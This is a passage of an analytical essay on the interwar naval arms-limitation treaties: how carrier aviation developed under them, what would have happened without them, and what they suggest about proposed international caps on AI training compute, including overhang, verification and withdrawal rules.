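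Geography would have led the navies to develop differently even without the treaties. The historian Geoffrey Till, whom Tsukamoto cites, considers the strategic environment the most important influence. Britain had to prepare for Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and German air raids on London in the First World War had given it good reason to put home air defence first. It also expected to fight in the Mediterranean, within range of land-based bombers, where a carrier with an armoured deck and fewer planes was a sensible choice.

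The gap between the navies is also easy to exaggerate. Till's chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) concludes that policymakers in all three countries underestimated naval air power, the British most and the Japanese least. But Britain was ahead in some respects, such as using radar to direct fighters from a ship. American observers saw this method in the winter of 1940–41, and the US Navy tested it on the *Yorktown* the following summer.

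British carrier innovation after the war strengthens the case for organisation. Hone and colleagues trace three inventions that let carriers operate jets: the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid. The British developed all three first. By then the Royal Navy had regained control of its aircraft and had six years of carrier warfare behind it. A permanent British dislike of new ideas therefore does not explain its earlier failures, though the war may have taught the navy as much as the change of control did.

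### If there had been no treaty

Without the Washington treaty, the battleship race might have continued. In that case, the United States would have finished its fifteen ships, Japan would have kept building its eight-eight fleet, and Britain would have built four G3s and then more battleships. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, Japan would have run out of money first and then had to choose between giving up its status as a major naval power and going to war.

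Andrade thinks that the American programme would probably never have been finished, and that even if it had been, Japan would have ended up well above 60 per cent of American strength. The second claim is less persuasive than the first, because Japan's navy minister had told parliament that the country could not sustain such a contest, and a government that could not pay for its programme would have gained little from American hesitation.

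British politicians were not keen either. In December 1920 the cabinet appointed a committee on the future of the capital ship. It split evenly and produced two contradictory reports, because half its members thought aircraft and submarines would soon make such ships obsolete. In 1921 Parliament voted £2.5 million towards replacing old ships. The navy's chief designer had estimated that a ship similar to the G3 would cost about £10 million, so the money voted was roughly 6 per cent of the cost of four. Peeks argues that the cabinet wanted the ships as a bargaining chip and hoped never to build them.

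Without the treaties, the most plausible outcome lies between a full race and no building at all. The United States would have completed the battleships that were nearly finished and perhaps some of the battlecruisers. Peeks reports that the General Board pressed for the battlecruisers, while the chief of naval operations and his planning staff thought the design did not suit their war plans. Britain would have found it hard to build nothing in reply, and might have managed two G3 battlecruisers.

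Without the treaties, building more battleships and battlecruisers would have left less for aviation. Each American battlecruiser needed about 1,300 men, so six would have needed 7,800, at a time when Congress was paying for about 86,000 enlisted sailors. The navy would have had to get more men, lay up older ships or take crews from elsewhere. Van Tol suggests that battleships might have crowded out carriers and their aircraft in this way. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would probably have been completed as battlecruisers, and Britain would not have had to convert or scrap the *Courageous* and *Glorious*.

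According to Peeks, American admirals wanted battlecruisers and carriers to scout together, and they felt the loss of the battlecruisers keenly even though the navy converted two of the hulls into carriers. Van Tol wonders whether American designers, without those hulls, would have followed British plans for a small carrier. The large carriers they drew in 1920 and 1921 suggest they would not have, though Congress would still have had to pay for one.

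If Congress had paid for the first large carrier in time for 1932 instead of 1927, the American navy would have missed Fleet Problem IX and about five years of practice. That loss would have been real but perhaps not decisive, since the navy would still have had nine years before Pearl Harbor. Van Tol notes that naval planes in the 1920s could not carry bombs that would sink a major warship, and that attacking with torpedoes was close to suicidal. Carriers became much more dangerous when engines and aircraft improved in the 1930s. The treaties had little to do with that progress, some of which was paid for by commercial aviation.

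The treaty probably did not prevent a larger carrier fleet either. Van Tol contradicts himself on this point. He says in one place that treaty constraints left too few carriers to experiment with several at once, and in another that there is no compelling evidence that the United States would have built more without the treaties. The second statement is better supported, because the navy did not use up its carrier allowance until 1940. The War College could have studied how to operate several carriers together without extra ships, but van Tol found no record that it did so in the 1930s.

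The counterfactual therefore supports the claim that the treaty moved effort towards carriers and cruisers, at least in the United States. It gives much less support to the claim that total innovation rose. The earlier experience with large carriers has to be weighed against the loss of the fast battleship and of skilled workers and factories in Britain.

### What the war can prove

*The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (Hone 1979) describes the treaty's purpose as leaving each country enough ships to defend itself while making it too risky to seek an offensive victory. The war then tested the fleets planned under those limits, but only briefly, because the American fleet changed so much.

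The United States had five first-line carriers in 1939 and had lost two of them by the end of October 1942. According to Hone and colleagues, American yards had built 17 large carriers, 8 light carriers and 77 small escort carriers by the end of the war. The navy ordered all of these after the treaty limits had expired. The victories of 1944 are therefore evidence of what American industry could do with unlimited money, and only indirectly of what the navy had learned under the treaties.

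There was an indirect link. Designers used their experience with the *Langley*, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* to plan the *Essex* class, and officers who had flown from those ships in the 1920s commanded the new ones. But some of the most important methods were new. Van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944, after years of trial and error. The information centre from which a carrier's crew tracked enemy aircraft grew out of experiments in 1941 and the battles of 1942.

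The battles of 1942 are better evidence about the treaty fleets, since most of the carriers on both sides dated from the treaty years. At Midway in June, planes from three American carriers sank the *Akagi*, *Kaga*, *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*. But American codebreakers had discovered the Japanese plan, and the dive-bombers arrived at a very lucky moment, so those few minutes of fighting are weak evidence about fifteen years of naval policy. Both fleets had also developed under the treaties, so the American victory could show at most that the Americans had made better use of them, not that treaties make navies fight better.

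Britain's record is similarly mixed. Its navy had the worst aircraft of the three, but it carried out the first major carrier raid of the war, a year before Pearl Harbor. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes flew from a British carrier to the Italian base at Taranto and put three battleships out of action.

According to Dingman, recent historians assess each navy separately. In their view, the Washington treaty prolonged Britain's superiority and made its admirals more conservative, which contributed to Britain's defeat in Southeast Asia. The struggle over ratios led Japan's admirals to concentrate on one decisive battle. They spent too much on the *Yamato* class and neglected intelligence and the protection of shipping against submarines. Treaty limits and tight budgets together made American admirals more inventive.

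Each of these verdicts is plausible on its own, but together they make the same treaties the cause of British complacency, Japanese obsession and American creativity. If the same limits can have such different effects, most of the explanation must lie in the navies themselves, as the comparison of their aviation also suggests.

Fighting ability is also a narrow way to judge an arms treaty. Japanese writers who had lived through the defeat reached almost the opposite conclusion to Morison's. They thought Japan had prospered and grown stronger relative to its rivals while the limits lasted, and might have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals.

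## What the naval treaties suggest about limits on AI

Writers have used the naval treaties to argue both for and against international limits on AI. The usual proposal would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model, much as the treaties capped the tonnage of a warship.

### Did the treaty favour the country that left?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the history as a warning shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks between the two governments but opposes any binding agreement. It says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, while the other members had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. It argues that the treaty only rearranged the competition, in a way that "favored the party willing to defect".

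The dates do not support this. Japan gave notice in December 1934, remained bound for two more years, and laid down the *Yamato* ten months after that. Its notice also ended the Washington treaty for everyone, so it did not leave its former partners constrained. Japan did build two badly overweight carriers before the limits expired, but it was cheating while still a member.

R Street would have a better case if it cited the second London treaty. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France accepted new limits that Japan refused, and as a result Britain built its new battleships with 14-inch guns. But the three governments raised the limit on battleship size in 1938, once they suspected that Japan was exceeding it.

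Leaving the treaties did not help Japan for long either. In 1941 its planners thought their fleet stood above the old ratio of 60 per cent of the American fleet, but they expected American building to reduce it to 30 per cent by 1944. R Street could correctly reply that a temporary advantage was enough to tempt Japan into war, but much of that advantage arose because Congress for years did not pay for all the ships the treaties allowed.

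The argument is stronger for AI if a short lead could be decisive. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large enough lead in AI might give one country a lasting advantage and so leave it little reason to accept monitoring. Nobody in 1936 thought that being first with a new battleship would give a country a permanent advantage.

### Did the treaties create an overhang?

Another objection is that a pause only stores up progress. Suppose governments ban the training of more capable models for five years while computer chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers could immediately train much larger models, and years of progress might arrive in months. This stored-up progress is called an overhang. If an overhang is likely, steady development might be safer than a pause followed by a jump.

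In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a December 2023 post for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technical progress and found only one case where an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. The land speed record barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Jet engines improved during that time, and when someone put one in a car, the record rose rapidly for two years, though not quite to its old trend.

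Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled people move to other fields while it lasts. The makers of the key input also lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly. The best reply, from a reader commenting at AI Impacts, is that computing power may be the main constraint on AI and will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

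A reader commenting on the post on LessWrong, an online forum, proposed the Washington treaty as the missing example. After the limits ended, the United States built only 10 battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. Heninger then found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power.

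The blogger behind Naval Gazing persuaded Heninger not to trust the data. The data mixed warships with support ships, and ships in service with ships in reserve, and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten at some points. Heninger concluded that no available dataset was accurate even to within a factor of two, and that a country's naval tonnage depended mostly on the international situation.

The reader replied that only carriers mattered, counted each escort carrier as 30 per cent of a large one, and calculated that the American force grew from 7.3 to 61.2, more than eightfold. The figure of 61.2 seems to include only new ships, since it equals 27 large carriers plus 30 per cent of the other 114. That total of 141 carriers is higher than the 102 that Hone and colleagues give for the US Navy, and the difference is close to the number of escort carriers that American yards built for Britain.

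Another participant objected that the carriers appeared because of the war. Without the treaties or the war, the US Navy would not have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945.

The timing supports this objection. If the treaty had been holding back carrier construction, construction should have surged in 1937. Instead, the United States laid down no carriers in 1937 or 1938, and Congress paid for a huge fleet only after France fell in 1940.

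Britain is a better example of an overhang. Its yards started no battleships for more than a decade, then laid down five in 1937. Some of that was delayed demand for replacements, though Britain was also arming against Germany. But because of the long pause, Britain had lost many of the workers and machines that made guns and armour, and the shortage slowed its rearmament. This fits Heninger's point that inputs decline during a pause.

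AI could still turn out differently, because battleship armour had almost no other buyers, whereas companies would want chips to run existing models even during a pause. How much chips improved would depend on the share of demand that came from training new models.

### Is there an equivalent of tonnage?

The main proposals for limiting AI count computing. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, but its objection is to counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It fairly points out that the number of parameters indicates little about what a model can do.

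The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until it can be made safe. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, four times the proposed limit.

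The case for limiting computing power is that it is a definite unit and that large amounts of it require expensive, specialised chips. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for chip time, trained models or engineering talent. But it also calls for the United States to deny advanced chips to China through strict export controls. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce those controls, they can probably count them well enough for a treaty. Smuggling that made counting hopeless would also undermine the export controls.

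Tonnage was an imperfect measure of fighting power. The carrier *Ranger* held almost twice as many aircraft per ton as the *Saratoga*, because its designers gave up speed and armour. Negotiators also had to decide what a ship's weight included, and they left out fuel. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice about whether to count computing power used after training. A cap on training alone would miss the new abilities that, according to Daley, some models gain when they use more computing power on each answer.

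The proposed cap restricts each training run but not the total, much as the Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons. Navies responded to that limit by building many cruisers of the maximum size, and developers might train many models just under the threshold. The LessWrong reader who proposed the naval example imagined a network of 10 to 100 such models, each trained separately and then combined. It is unclear how closely such a network could match the ability of a single large model.

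### Better algorithms and smaller models

Substitution is the most serious problem for a cap on computing. When a treaty limited battleships, navies put more effort into cruisers, which could do only some of the same work. Better algorithms might fully make up for a cap, because they could let a developer get the same abilities from less computing.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a cap would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match DeepSeek's R1 within Scher and colleagues' limit after two years. After five years, the length Finke proposes for a first agreement, a developer at the limit could match a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing at the start.

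Chinese developers provide the best recent evidence, because American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Dodge and Hochberg report that it was good enough to replace leading American systems for many tasks. They also cite a training cost of under $6 million, which comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

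By 2026, the best Chinese models were around seven months behind the best American ones, according to Finke. That is a small gap for an industry with much less computing power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) quotes a claim by the American AI company Anthropic that tighter controls would give the United States roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

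However, Chinese companies did not close the gap through efficiency alone. Anthropic accuses them of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly did this. They also cite a Singapore case over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains these examples.

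Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work because they bind only one side, which can learn from a rival that is still free to train larger models. If a cap bound everyone, there would be no new, larger models to copy, so progress might slow more than the Chinese experience suggests. But every developer would also have the same strong reason to improve its algorithms, including American companies that can now buy more chips instead.

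Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also restricting research on algorithms that would advance AI towards superintelligence. The naval treaties banned building oversized battleships but not designing them, and Japanese designers spent more than two years on the *Yamato* while the limits were in force. A research ban would address the problem directly, but it would be much harder to check, because a few researchers are easier to hide than a shipyard. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

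Companies can also slow down without a treaty. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. By that standard, a pause in the largest training runs matters only as far as it delays those capabilities, and if research on algorithms continued, the delay would plausibly be shorter than the pause.

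### What a rival could see

Anyone near a shipyard could see a battleship under construction and count its guns. A large data centre is also hard to hide because, as Daley points out, it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and cooling, and parts from a concentrated supply chain. But outsiders cannot tell whether its operators are using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

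Checking would therefore require records or inspectors, which the naval treaties did without. Daley warns that these could also reveal trade secrets and military work, so the inspected country would want to limit access, and its rival would then ask for more. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban, R Street's other historical example, is closer to this problem than anything the Japanese navy did.

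How visible a violation is also depends on where governments set the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024, outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves half of that, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is strict enough to keep a permitted group from getting there quickly. But 400 H100s could do it in about two months, would cost about $12.5 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

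A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since only enormous data centres could break it, but it would permit more dangerous models. This trade-off was weaker for the naval negotiators, because even a small battleship was hard to hide.

A small violation of limits on AI could also matter more than a small violation of the naval treaties. The overweight cruisers of the 1930s were tolerable because an extra thousand tons made a ship only slightly better. A model trained in secret might also be only slightly better, but it could have a dangerous ability, and its owner could copy it at almost no cost. As Daley says, learning about the model after it has been trained and copied is informative but comes too late to be a warning.

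### Building time and the right to leave

The Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, and a battleship took three or four years to build. Finke applies similar reasoning to AI and recommends four months' notice for a country that leaves because of extraordinary events. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would take 12 months. Relative to building time, four months' notice is not very different from the 1922 rule.

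A country that withdrew from a treaty capping AI training might not need to build anything. It could already have large data centres running permitted models for customers, and could switch them to training as soon as its notice of withdrawal expired. Reassigning chips would be much quicker than rearming Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers, which were designed to take bigger guns later but still needed time in a dockyard to get them.

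Governments could reduce this risk by also capping the total number of chips, which would go further than any naval treaty did. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the arms treaties of 1868 to 1936 restricted weapons or their use, but never the science and technology behind them. The Washington treaty, for example, limited battleships but did not limit steel production. A cap on chips would restrict ordinary businesses and researchers as well as the projects that worried governments.

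Finke would leave the right to withdraw out of an AI treaty if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the Washington treaty's relative success. That lesson is reasonable, although the Washington treaty did let members leave after a long fixed term. Finke also gets some of the naval history wrong, saying that Japan gave notice of its withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period. Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing, and the treaty's minimum term was under 15 years.

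Finke includes a right to withdraw because an outsider might acquire enough chips to catch up with the members. The naval treaties' escalator clauses dealt with a similar problem by letting members raise the limits without leaving, as Britain, France and the United States did for battleships in 1938. An AI agreement could raise its computing cap in the same way, if members noticed the outsider's progress in time.
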